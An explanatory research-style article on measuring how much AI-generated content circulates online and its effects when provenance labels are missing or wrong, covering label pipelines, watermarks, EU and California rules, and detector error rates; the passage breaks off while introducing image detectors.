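# Estimating the Societal Effects of AI Content When Provenance Labels Are Noisy or Missing

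## What is being estimated, and what a provenance label records

Generative AI models produce text, images, audio and video, and since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 a good deal of their output has appeared on websites, in newspapers and on social media. Social scientists want to know how much of it there is and how it affects the people who encounter it. Both questions require them to distinguish AI content, meaning anything that a generative model produced or substantially edited, from content that people made. Some files carry a provenance signal, which is machine-readable evidence of origin such as metadata or a hidden watermark. Some items have a provenance label, a notice from the platform or creator telling viewers that the item is AI content. When neither is available, a researcher can run a detector, software that infers AI origin from the words or pixels alone.

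The simplest study collects posts from a platform and compares the likes or shares of those that carry an AI label with those of the rest. But the rest includes AI content too, sometimes a lot of it. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) checked 500 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by hand. The posts found with search words such as "flood" and "war" included 43 deepfakes, realistic fabrications that a viewer could take for authentic, and only 14 of these carried a platform's AI label. Of all the AI content in the sample, which included 3D-rendered footage, 58% had either a label or a visible disclosure such as a watermark. For *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), the research group AI Forensics collected TikTok posts twice and found no label on 58% of the AI content in one collection and 41% in the other. Newspapers disclose AI use even less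 often. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) read 200 articles that a detector had flagged and found a disclosure in 7.

### Prevalence, exposure and effect

Missing labels do different damage to different estimates, so it matters which quantity a study is after.

Prevalence is the share of items in a collection that are AI content, so it is undefined until the collection is specified. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of a random sample of English-language web pages from July 2026. The share was over a third among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, but only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and those pages are not a random subset. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay,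 Pan and colleagues (2026) put the share at 23.6% for August 2026. Their figure covers all languages and corrects for detector errors, but it excludes pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. They calculate that without this filter their detector would flag roughly 13% to 19% of English-language pages, so the filter explains only part of the gap with the 10% figure.

Exposure is how much AI content people actually see, for example the share of their views that go to it. AI pages that nobody opens raise prevalence but not exposure. Views are also very unevenly distributed. The deepfakes that Rijsbosch and colleagues found had a median of 160,000 views and an average of 8 million, so a handful of them must account for most of the viewing. Nobody has view counts for the whole web, so Visokay and colleagues use PageRank, which estimates how much time a person following links at random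 would spend on each site. The most central sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, held 4.2% of the pages in their data but 30.2% of the PageRank, and 11.6% of those sites' pages contained AI text in August 2026. The least central sites held 38.0% of the pages and 21.3% of the PageRank, and 27.5% of their pages contained AI text. By this measure, exposure to AI text should be lower than its prevalence. However, links are only a rough guide to what people read, and crawlers cannot reach much of social media.

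An effect is what changes because content is AI-made, or because people see that content. The unit of study is the post if the question is whether a post gets more reactions because a model wrote it, and the person if the question is whether someone who scrolls past fabricated war footage comes away with false beliefs about the war. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) took the post as the unit in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*. They scored 995,629 LinkedIn posts with EditLens, a detector that rates from 0 to 1 how heavily AI wrote or edited a text. Among authors with at least two posts, a post that scored 0.1 higher than the same author's other posts drew 1.5% more engagement (reactions plus comments).

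### What would make a difference an effect

That 1.5% is an association. Statisticians define an effect through potential outcomes, an idea that goes back to Jerzy Neyman and that Donald Rubin extended to studies without experiments. Every post has two of them. Write Y(1) for the engagement it would get if AI had made it, and Y(0) for the engagement it would get if a person had. The effect of AI origin on that post is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody ever sees both numbers, since a post has only one origin, and so researchers settle for averages over groups of posts. Let A be a post's true status, 1 for AI content and 0 for human-made, and let E stand for an average. Then:

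Average effect on the AI items = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A = 1]

Average effect on the other items = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A = 0]

To estimate how AI posts have affected engagement so far, a platform needs the average effect over AI items. To predict what will happen when the remaining authors take up AI, it needs the average effect over the other items. These averages can differ widely because people do not choose at random which work to give to AI. On LinkedIn, the fifth of authors with the highest AI scores devoted 1.6% of their posts to politics, compared with 5.9% for the lowest fifth. They devoted 18.9% to labor and employment, compared with 12.3% for the lowest fifth. An average over AI posts therefore gives more weight to career advice and is a poor guide to what AI would do for a political post.

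A plain comparison of AI posts with human posts gives neither average on its own. It gives:

E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0] = average effect on the AI items + (E[Y(0) | A = 1] − E[Y(0) | A = 0])

The bracket at the end is the difference that would exist between the groups even if people had made everything. If authors mostly use AI for announcements that would have done well anyway, the bracket is positive and the comparison overstates the effect. Wu and colleagues shrink the bracket by comparing each author's posts with one another, which keeps differences in authors' followings from being mistaken for a benefit of AI. Posts by the same author still differ, and it is not always clear whether those differences belong in the effect or the bracket. Ten features of the posts, chiefly their length and their lack of links, accounted for 92.4% of the association with engagement. The association would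 look the same whether AI made the posts longer, which would make length part of the effect, or authors used AI when they had more to say, which would put length in the bracket.

Y(0) is hard to define for a post that would not exist without AI, and an average over posts does not account for that post's absence. The study may include such posts, because authors whose AI scores rose by 0.1 or more during the study posted 10.7% more often in its second half, while authors whose scores barely changed posted 5.7% less often. However, authors whose scores fell also posted 4.5% more often, so AI may not fully explain the increase.

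### What a label records

None of these definitions refers to labels. A label records that the creator declared AI involvement or that the platform's software found something it treats as a mark of AI. On Instagram and TikTok, Rijsbosch and colleagues traced roughly 40% of the AI labels to creators. A missing label means that neither event left a trace on the post, and does not show that a person made it. Labels go missing for technical reasons, such as lost metadata, but an AI post can also lack a label without breaking any rule. Instagram requires creators to label photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio, but not images. X does not require them to label anything.

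A label can also be wrong, and a creator who gets one by mistake may have no way to contest it. According to *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), 13 platforms state that they label AI content automatically, but only Pinterest and Vimeo offered an appeal for human-made work labeled by mistake. YouTube now lets creators remove the labels that its new internal detection system applies.

Expert judgement can't simply be treated as the truth either. Annotators found no clear sign of AI in five AI-labelled posts in the hand-checked sample, even after spending a good deal of time on each. The labels may have been wrong, or the fakes may have been too good to detect, which is the explanation Rijsbosch and colleagues lean towards. An item's true status is whether it really is AI content, and a researcher usually cannot observe this.

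### How much AI makes something AI content

AI involvement comes in degrees, from fixing the commas in somebody's draft to writing a whole article from a one-line prompt, so an item's true status depends on where researchers draw the line. They draw it in different places. The survey in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) counted anything that generative AI had created or modified "entirely or in part", and defined partial cases as those where AI adds, replaces, removes or reconstructs some of the existing material. Rijsbosch and colleagues also counted partial cases but set a lower limit, so that inserting an object or altering a face makes a video AI content, while cropping or adjusting colour does not. Wu and colleagues drew no line and used the score directly, so their estimate compares slightly more AI involvement with slightly less.

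Whether mixed articles count as AI-generated can change an estimate substantially. Russell and colleagues ran the commercial detector Pangram on 186,507 newspaper articles from the summer of 2025. It classified 5.2% as AI-generated, or 9.1% when articles mixing human and AI passages were included. In 44,803 opinion pieces from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, including mixed articles raised the share from 0.11% to 0.96%, nearly nine times as much. Because a change in cut-off affects some estimates proportionally more than others, it may also change how outlets or genres rank. Two detectors can also disagree because they use different cut-offs. When Russell and colleagues ran a second detector, GPTZero, on 1,000 articles, it agreed with Pangram on 98.4% of those Pangram had classified as human-written but only 78.4% of those it had classified as AI-generated.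 They attribute most of that gap to how the detectors treat mixed text.

Even an explicit numerical cut-off is partly a convention, so true status is always relative to the cut-off stated. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* counts a page as showing signs of AI if it scores 0.2 or more on a 0–1 scale, using a detector from the same family as the one Wu and colleagues used. The researchers picked 0.2 because it brought the results close to those of the developer's commercial product. That is a sensible reason, but pages scoring 0.19 and 0.21 fall into different categories only because of that choice. The cut-off also changes what an effect means, because Y(1) depends on whether "AI-made" includes drafts that a model polished or only text that a model wrote from scratch.

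### Error rates and an invented platform

Once a cut-off is in place, two rates describe how accurate labels and detectors are. The detection rate, or sensitivity, is the share of AI content that gets a flag. The false-positive rate, or one minus specificity, is the share of human-made content that gets one. An AI item with no flag is a miss, and a study that relies on labels counts it as human-made.

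Both rates start from the true status and give the chance of a label. Researchers stand at the other end, with the label in hand, and want to know the make-up of each group: what share of the labelled items really is AI content, and what share of the unlabelled ones. That depends on prevalence as well. With prevalence p, detection rate d and false-positive rate f:

AI share of the labelled items = pd / [pd + (1 − p)f]

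AI share of the unlabelled items = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

An invented platform carries 100,000 posts, of which 10,000 are AI content by its researchers' stated cut-off. Its labels have a detection rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 1%. These rates are made up, but 60% is close to the 58% of AI items on which Rijsbosch and colleagues found a label or visible disclosure, and 1% is about the share of pages from before ChatGPT that Pew Research Center's detector flagged. The posts then divide as follows.

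| | Labelled as AI | No label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI content | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Human-made | 900 | 89,100 | 90,000 |
| Total | 6,900 | 93,100 | 100,000 |

AI content makes up 87.0% of the labelled posts and 4.3% of the unlabelled ones. The labels match the true status of 95.1% of all posts, compared with 90% if the platform had no labels at all. Egami and Shin (2026) warn in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* that measurement errors can substantially bias an analysis even when accuracy is above 90%.

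On this platform, 30% of viewers share an AI post and 20% share a human-made one, so the true difference is 10 percentage points. Suppose that 20% of viewers would also have shared the AI posts if people had made them. The AI posts then have no head start, and the 10 points are the average effect of AI on those posts. The example doesn't specify what effect AI would have on the 90,000 human-made posts. Every post has the same number of viewers, so exposure is 10%, the same as prevalence. Whether the labels miss an AI post doesn't depend on how widely viewers share it, and viewers ignore the labels.

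The last two assumptions are generous. AI Forensics found no statistically significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI posts on TikTok. That result is consistent with the assumptions, but it is equally consistent with labels reducing engagement on posts that would otherwise have done better.

A researcher studying this platform sees the bottom row of the table and the sharing rate in each of its two columns, but not the rows above or the 10 points.

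## How labels go missing between generation and the feed

The hypothetical platform labels 60% of its AI posts. A rate like that reflects losses at several stages. The generation tool may not embed a provenance signal, the signal may be lost before upload, or the platform may not check for it. If no automatic label results, the creator can still add one by hand. Researchers then have to obtain the labels, which platforms do not make easy.

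### The marks a tool can leave

The simplest signal is metadata, text fields stored in a file with the picture or sound. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, maintains a field called Digital Source Type, which can record that a trained model produced an image. Meta AI marks its images this way. Anyone can change or delete the field.

Content Credentials are digitally signed metadata that follow a standard published by an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The signature lets software check that nobody has altered the record since the tool wrote it. But the signature doesn't help if the whole record is lost, because the file then looks just like one that never had credentials.

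An invisible watermark is a faint pattern in an image or sound recording that software can detect but people can't see or hear. Google's version is called SynthID. Because the pattern is part of the image or sound itself, it can survive a change of file format that removes the metadata, but outsiders can check for it only with software that the developer makes available. Text can be watermarked too. The model slightly favours some words over others according to a secret rule, and software that has the rule can recognise the pattern in a long enough passage. In *The Watermarking Era*, Uuk (2026) reported that Anthropic had set out how it would mark text written by its model Claude. A short comment has few words to carry such a pattern, and metadata is lost when someone copies the words into a post.

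Some tools also add a visible mark such as a logo. In Rijsbosch and colleagues' hand-checked sample, 31 of the 141 AI-generated or 3D-rendered posts had a visible mark or a written disclosure in the picture. On 14 of those 31, the mark was only a small Gemini sign in the bottom right corner.

In September 2026, the same team generated 17 images and videos with ten popular tools and inspected the files to see which marks the tools add. Fifteen had an AI field in their metadata, and the team could also verify Content Credentials for 11 of these. Four had a SynthID watermark. The two files from the generator Luma had only a visible logo. Some companies may use watermarks that outsiders cannot detect, but on this evidence most marked files depend on metadata, which is the easiest signal to lose.

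### Models that people run themselves

Companies run products like these on their own servers, so they can mark a file before the user receives it. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone with a good enough computer can download them and generate images at home. Marking is then usually a separate step in the software that runs the model, and whoever runs that software decides whether to include it. Some people will leave it out to deceive, and others will use a program whose author never put it in. A developer can try to train a watermark into the weights so that every output has it, but users often train open models further, which can weaken the watermark.

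Nobody knows how much of what people see on social media comes from such models. The audits described below don't measure this share, because they all used commercial tools that mostly mark their output. Their results therefore apply to AI content from mainstream products and are too optimistic for a feed with a lot of content from these other models.

### From the file to the dataset

A mark also has to last until upload. Saving a copy in another format, taking a screenshot or sending a clip through a messaging app produces a new file, often without the old metadata. Some people remove marks on purpose. Watermarks hold up better than metadata, though heavy editing can damage them.

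Platforms also strip marks. Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their test posts wherever the platforms allowed it and repeated their checks. Most of the original signals were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's own verification tools could find. The original post can still be labelled, because a platform can read the metadata before discarding it. But someone who saves a labelled clip and posts it elsewhere may be uploading a file without any readable signal. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the files that people download. People copy popular posts most, so this loss may most affect the posts with the widest reach.

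If the mark does arrive, the platform has to look for it in the right place. From a March 2026 audit, the IPTC inferred what three platforms seemed to be reading in files that Google, OpenAI and Meta had all marked. LinkedIn read Content Credentials but not the Digital Source Type field, so it recognised everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta. Instagram read the field but not the credentials. Pinterest looked at both, but could interpret only OpenAI's credentials, because Google used a more complex version of the same standard.

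Creators can make up for some of this by labeling their own posts. In a follow-up to *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, AI Forensics studied TikTok accounts that mass-produce AI videos. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, it found creator labels on 30% of the posts, disclosures in the captions of 12%, and TikTok's own labels on 1%. TikTok accepts a caption or a hashtag sticker as a valid disclosure, so a creator can comply and still leave no label for a researcher to count. Creators also have a reason not to disclose, since several studies have found that a label can reduce engagement.

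The last loss happens during data collection. Platforms' official research interfaces leave out AI labels, so Rijsbosch and colleagues had to scrape them from post metadata on Instagram and TikTok and from the web page's code on X and YouTube. About 40% of Instagram's AI labels appeared only in the post description, which takes a click or two to open. Suppose the invented platform also showed 40% of its labels only in the description. A researcher who recorded only what appears on the post itself would find 3,600 of the 6,000 correct labels, and the detection rate in their data would be 36%. The results may also depend on the date of collection, because platforms may label old posts retroactively.

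### Multiplying the stages

Write m for the share of AI posts that the tool marks, s for the share of those marks that survive until upload, r for the share of surviving marks that the platform reads and turns into a label, and c for the share of the remaining AI posts that creators disclose. The detection rate is then:

d = m × s × r + (1 − m × s × r) × c

On the invented platform m, s and r are each 80%, and c is 18%.

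| Stage | Rate | AI posts |
|---|---|---|
| All AI posts | | 10,000 |
| The tool marks the file | 80% | 8,000 |
| The mark survives until upload | 80% | 6,400 |
| The platform reads it and adds a label | 80% | 5,120 |
| The creator discloses one of the other 4,880 | 18% | 878 |
| Labelled in the end | 60% | 5,998 |

No stage does badly, yet almost half of the AI posts get no automatic label (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%).

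The multiplication is exact when each rate describes the posts that got through the previous stage. Published rates rarely do. One team measures how many tools mark their output, and another measures how many uploads a platform labels, using different files in different months. Multiplying their rates assumes that the stages fail independently. Suppose instead that each 80% is the share of all 10,000 AI posts that would get past that stage. If the same 2,000 posts fail at every stage, 8,000 get an automatic label. If the failures never overlap, each stage removes a different 2,000, and only 4,000 get one. The same three rates are therefore compatible with anywhere from 40% to 80% of AI posts being labeled automatically.

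Stages tend to be correlated because the same choices affect several of them. In the March audit, LinkedIn labelled all the AI content from two companies' tools and none from the third's, or about two thirds overall. That average would be quite different on a platform where most creators used Meta AI. Someone who wants to pass off a fabricated war video as real is also unlikely to disclose it and has a reason to choose a tool that leaves no mark. If a platform labels 70% of 8,000 harmless AI posts and 20% of 2,000 deceptive ones, its overall detection rate is 60%, and a researcher who applied that rate to the deceptive posts would overestimate their labelling threefold.

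### What the audits found

The most complete evidence on real posts comes from the audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues. At the end of August 2026, they searched Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube from fresh accounts, using 15 words connected to social risks, such as "war", "police" and "migrants", and five AI words, such as "deepfake". Removing duplicates, old posts and posts with several pictures or videos left 10,722 posts. Labels appeared on 34% of the Instagram posts, 21% of those on TikTok, 12% on YouTube and 5% on X. These figures can't show which platform labels best, because nobody knows how much AI content each one carried.

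That requires judging each post's true status, so the team drew the 500 posts for its hand check at random, with fixed numbers from each platform and type of search word. Three coders judged the first 50 together, and pairs of coders judged the rest. They classed 177 posts as wholly or partly generated or manipulated, and 75 of those as deepfakes. Searches for the risk words found 43 of the deepfakes, and 14 of these had labels. That is a rate of 33%, though with so few posts a standard 95% interval runs from roughly 20% to 47%. Across all AI content from the risk searches, between 20% and 50% had a label or visible disclosure, depending on the platform. Rates were much higher for posts found with the AI words, perhaps because people who write "madewithai" under a video are also willing to label it.

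The coders' judgements were fairly, but not highly, reliable. Working separately, pairs agreed on whether a post was generated or manipulated 83% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.68. They settled disagreements by discussion. Because they coded a post as AI only when they saw clear signs of it, they probably missed the most convincing fakes. If platforms miss those too, the true labelling rates are lower than the reported ones. The sample also differs from a normal feed because a fifth of it was collected using AI-related words, so the overall rate of 58% is probably too high for the feed at large.

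The team's second test used 17 files it had generated itself, so it did not have to judge which content was AI-generated. It uploaded the files as public posts from an empty account and checked for automatic labels after 24 hours. YouTube takes only video, so there were 59 uploads in all, and the platforms labelled 36 of them (61%). They labelled every upload from Google's Gemini, but only one of the seven from Kling AI and four of the seven from OpenAI. Some results are hard to explain. The videos from Kling and from another generator, HappyHorse, had the same kind of AI field in their metadata, yet Instagram and YouTube labelled only the HappyHorse video.

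Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, had already run two similar tests. In October 2025, it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms, which labelled 169 of them. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own tools. In March 2026, Indicator posted more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools.

| Platform | Indicator, October 2025 | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
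|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | | 15 of 105 images (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| TikTok | only content from its in-app tool | about a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| YouTube | | about half | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| X | not tested | not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| LinkedIn | | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 55% of images | 67% | not tested |
| All uploads | 169 of 516 (33%) | | 36 of 59 (61%) |

The columns differ in their tools and in their mix of images and video, so part of the rise may come from the choice of files, but some of it is probably real. Indicator found improvement on every platform except Instagram between its own two tests, and by September Instagram was labelling files from Google and OpenAI, whose credentials it had apparently ignored in March. A researcher who counted Instagram's labels in spring and again in autumn would see a large increase even if creators had posted the same amount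 of AI content.

Both sets of uploads are close to a best case for labelling, because the files came straight from the tool and nobody had edited, copied or screenshotted them. That helps to explain why platforms labelled 61% of the test uploads but only 33% of the deepfakes in the risk searches, even though the deepfakes' creators could have added labels themselves and the test account never did. The September uploads came from one account on one day, so a different account or date might have given different results. Indicator found that the device used for the upload also affected whether a post got a label.

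### Labels on human work

A photographer who removes a power line with an AI tool can end up with an AI field in the photo's metadata. Meta's policy, as *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* quotes it, is to consider a label when a file "has a signal that shows it was edited using AI". In 2024 photographers complained that Meta had labeled their retouched pictures "Made with AI", and Meta changed the wording to "AI info". Whether such a label is an error depends on how much AI editing a study requires before it counts an image as AI content. Rijsbosch and colleagues count the removal of an object, so they would class the photo without its power line as AI content, but another study might not.

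Detectors can also make mistakes that don't depend on any cut-off, such as flagging a video made without AI tools. YouTube's internal system may do this, though the company doesn't say how the system works. Creators can remove that system's labels, but not those based on more reliable signals.

None of the audits uploaded human-made files, so none measured a false-positive rate. The hand-checked sample gives a rough idea. The coders did not class 323 of its 500 posts as generated or manipulated. Five of those 323 carried an AI label, though the coders found no clear sign of AI in them. If people made all 323, the false-positive rate is about 1.5%, and if the five were fakes, it is zero. On the invented platform, raising the rate from 1% to 1.5% would increase the number of wrongly labelled posts from 900 to 1,350, or 18% of all labelled posts.

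### What the law requires

According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, companies that provide generative AI systems must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format, unless the system only assists with standard editing. Deployers, who use these systems professionally, must visibly disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it or an editor takes responsibility for it. Someone who makes a deepfake for fun and posts it on a personal account has no duty to disclose it.

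These rules have applied since 2 August 2026, except that a July amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) confirmed on 2 December that this grace period had ended. The same duty now applies to old and new systems, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Content from before 2 August needs no retroactive label, so older posts will stay as patchily labelled as they are now.

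Article 50 doesn't require platforms to label anything their users post. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks, and it lists prominent markings on deepfakes as one way to do so. If every tool marked its output and nothing else changed, the invented platform's automatic labels would rise only from 51% to 64% of AI posts, and its detection rate only from 60% to 70%.

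*Governance of AI-Generated Content* describes China as the only country with nationwide rules that require labels on every kind of AI content, including when people distribute it in public online spaces.

California's law does not cover text. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains that since 2 August, providers with more than a million monthly users must put hidden marks in images, video and audio and let users add a visible one. They must also publish a free tool for checking content. Each tool only has to recognise its own company's output, so a researcher with a video of unknown origin may have to try several. From January 2027, websites that host models for download may not knowingly offer models that don't mark their output, according to Mayer Brown's *New Obligations Under the California AI Transparency Act and Companion Chatbot Law* (2025).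 That rule covers open-weight models, but not copies that people have already downloaded.

California's duties for large platforms begin on the same date. The law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), requires them to detect provenance signals, show users what the signals contain and, where technically feasible, avoid knowingly stripping them. This covers the two stages that Article 50 leaves to the platforms' discretion. Platforms may still ignore signals that don't follow widely adopted standards, and they have no duty to work out the origin of a file that arrives without a signal.

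## How well detectors replace missing labels

When a post has no label, a detector can still analyse its text or images. Text detectors have become very good at recognising prose that a chatbot wrote from a one-line request. They do worse when the writer makes some effort to disguise it, and specialised image detectors miss most of the fakes that circulate as news photographs.

### How a text detector reaches a verdict

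Many text detectors are classifiers, usually neural networks, trained on large numbers of human and AI texts to tell the two apart. The network learns whatever patterns separate the two groups and gives each new text a score, usually between 0 and 1. Pangram, one such detector, cuts a long text into segments, scores each one and then produces a verdict on the whole, as Russell and colleagues describe. Its developer also looks for human texts that the network wrongly flags and trains it on those, which should reduce false positives.

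Other detectors test how predictable a text is. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so one can run a finished text through such a model and record how probable each of its actual words was. The usual summary is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here n is the number of words and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to word i, given the words before it. If the model gave every word a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity is 10, and at 1 in 50 it is 50. AI models tend to choose probable words, so low perplexity counts as evidence that AI wrote the text. GPTZero combines perplexity with burstiness, which is how much predictability varies over the text.

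People also write predictable prose, such as research abstracts full of stock phrases. Binoculars, an open-source test, tries to account for this with a second language model. It divides the text's perplexity by the perplexity that the second model's own predictions would have at the same points. A low ratio means the text is more predictable than its subject alone would explain.

*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that a detector, unlike a plagiarism checker, has nothing comparable to a copied passage to show as evidence. Nobody can check an individual verdict against evidence, so researchers have to rely on error rates from tests.

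### What the threshold does

The score becomes a flag only after someone picks a threshold. If s is the score and τ the threshold, the detector flags every text with s ≥ τ, and the two error rates follow:

detection rate = P(s ≥ τ, given AI content)

false-positive rate = P(s ≥ τ, given human-made content)

Raising the threshold τ can only lower both the share of AI text caught and the share of human text wrongly flagged. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) measured this trade-off on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés, and on matching passages from four AI models. The misses below are for text by Claude Opus 4, which two of the three detectors found hardest to detect.

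| Detector | False positives at 0.1 / 0.5 / 0.9 | Misses at 0.1 / 0.5 / 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.10% / 0% / 0% | 1.2% / 2.2% / 2.9% |
| GPTZero | 0.71% / 0.71% / 0.71% | 2.9% / 2.9% / 3.0% |
| Originality.ai | 0.27% / 0.11% / 0.11% | 29.9% / 37.3% / 42.4% |

GPTZero's rates barely change with the threshold, presumably because it scores almost every text near 0 or near 1. But if Originality.ai performed on the hypothetical platform's posts as it did on these passages, lowering its threshold from 0.9 to 0.1 would catch 1,253 more of the 10,000 AI posts and wrongly flag 144 more of the 90,000 human ones.

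At the same threshold, two detectors can flag very different shares of human texts. Figures reproduced in *Who Writes What* (Li and Wan, 2025) show that the open-source tool GLTR flagged 99.3% of human texts at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.05% at 0.95. Binoculars flagged none at 0.5. To make the detectors comparable, Li and Wan set each one's threshold so that it flags 5% of human texts. That rate would be far too high for a study of prevalence, since on the invented platform it would add 4,500 human posts to at most 10,000 correct flags.

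Jabarian and Imas also tuned the threshold for each genre on the test passages themselves. Originality.ai then missed no more than 4.4% of Claude Opus 4's text in any genre, with thresholds ranging from 0.003 for novels to 0.72 for résumés. These results are a best case, because researchers who don't know which of their own items are AI-generated can't tune thresholds this way.

### Recent tests on text

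The research group Epoch AI tested the versions of three commercial detectors available in June 2026. It used 495 human-written passages of about 500 words, all older than ChatGPT and by established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 wrote a total of 297 passages from prompts of a few words, and another 297 after being shown five passages by one of these writers and told to imitate the style.

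| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 (4%) |
| Short prompt, missed | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 | 1 of 297 |
| Style imitation, missed | 30 of 297 (10%) | 32 of 297 (11%) | 53 of 297 (18%) |
| Scientific imitations only, missed | 25 of 99 | 24 of 99 | 29 of 99 |

Pangram missed 16 of the 33 passages in which Gemini imitated a scientist. Pangram and GPTZero sometimes return a "mixed" verdict, which Epoch AI counted as a miss because a model had written the whole passage. Counting it as a detection would lower Pangram's miss rate across all the imitations from 10.1% to 6.1%.

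In 2025, at a threshold of 0.5, Originality.ai wrongly flagged almost no human text but missed over a third of Claude Opus 4's text. By 2026, it caught nearly all AI text written from plain prompts but wrongly flagged 10% of the human fiction. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also found that it leaned towards calling text AI. The test texts and settings differed, but vendors also update their detectors without notice, so an error rate applies to only one version of a product.

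Humanizers are programs that rewrite AI text to get it past detectors. In Jabarian and Imas's test, Pangram largely held up against the humanizer StealthGPT, while GPTZero missed about half or more of the rewritten text in most genres. But in a later test, for *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash polish or rewrite 642 published abstracts from four academic fields, then ran the results through the humanizer Undetectable AI. Pangram and GPTZero each missed more than 95% of the AI versions. People who spread fabricated stories for a living can buy such tools, so the detection rate for their posts may be close to zero.

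### Length, language and writer

Short texts give a detector less evidence. GPTZero missed 5% of Amazon reviews written by Gemini and 13% of those under 50 words. Originality.ai did not score some passages that short, so Jabarian and Imas had to leave it out of the comparison. Many social media posts are shorter than 50 words, and a researcher who drops the unscored ones ends up studying longer posts.

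Detector performance also differs by language. On the same non-English AI texts, Pangram 4 caught 71% and the open detector that Visokay and colleagues used for their web-wide estimate caught 36%. Apparent differences in AI use between countries could therefore be differences in how well the detector handles their languages.

The best-known bias is against people writing in a second language. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) includes a 2023 test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of essays from the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays that all seven flagged had especially low perplexity. The detectors flagged fewer TOEFL essays after the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, and flagged more of the eighth-graders'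 essays after it simplified the vocabulary. This is good evidence that the detectors were reacting to limited vocabulary.

It is less clear how far this applies to current commercial products. Turnitin reported that its detector treated the two groups differently only on texts under 300 words. Epoch AI's human passages all came from well-known writers, so the zeros in its table don't settle the question. The problem persists in open detectors. Li and Wan ran nine of them on 5,138 essays by learners and native speakers, and on essays by 12 models prompted to write like those people. Proficiency and language environment (whether English was a native, second or foreign language) affected the accuracy of almost every detector, while gender and field of study affected only some.

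Comparisons between groups of writers can mislead because the groups may also differ in what they write about. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing 135,389 texts by non-native speakers, from a commercial editing service, before and after a human editor corrected them. On the texts from 2018 to 2022, which are almost certainly human-written, the false-positive rates of 13 open detectors ranged from 0% for Binoculars to 100% for a simple predictability test. Editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's rate from 25.2% to 31.6% and lowered MAGE's from 16.7% to 7.6%. All of these rates depend on a common threshold of 0.5, which is poorly suited to some of the detectors. The opposite changes are harder to dismiss, because the author and content of each text stayed the same.

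### Partly AI text

Karr and colleagues' experiment also covers abstracts that AI reworked rather than wrote from scratch. For the abstracts from 2013 to 2015, Pangram flagged 97% of the versions that Gemini wrote from the article alone and 64% of the versions in which Gemini only reworked the existing abstract. GPTZero flagged 84% and 38%, respectively. Whether the unflagged reworked abstracts count as misses depends on the study's cut-off for AI content. The prompt asked for better prose with at least some changes, which goes further than correcting punctuation.

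*MixDetect* (2026) reports that most older detectors can't measure degrees of editing, while newer ones add a third category for mixed or edited text. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), however, GPTZero's false-positive rate per essay rose tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" verdicts and accepted low-confidence ones. Detectors can also exclude some kinds of AI involvement. Pangram 4.1's documentation excludes AI translations, as *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes, although many definitions would count a translated post as AI content.

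### Images and video

Image detectors are mostly classifiers that respond to traces a generator leaves in the pixels. People can also ask a general-purpose AI model whether a picture is AI-generated. For *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested both methods on 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online, most of them around news events, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Human reviewers confirmed every fake from evidence such as the creator's admission or the original photograph, and the team did not use detectors to choose the images.

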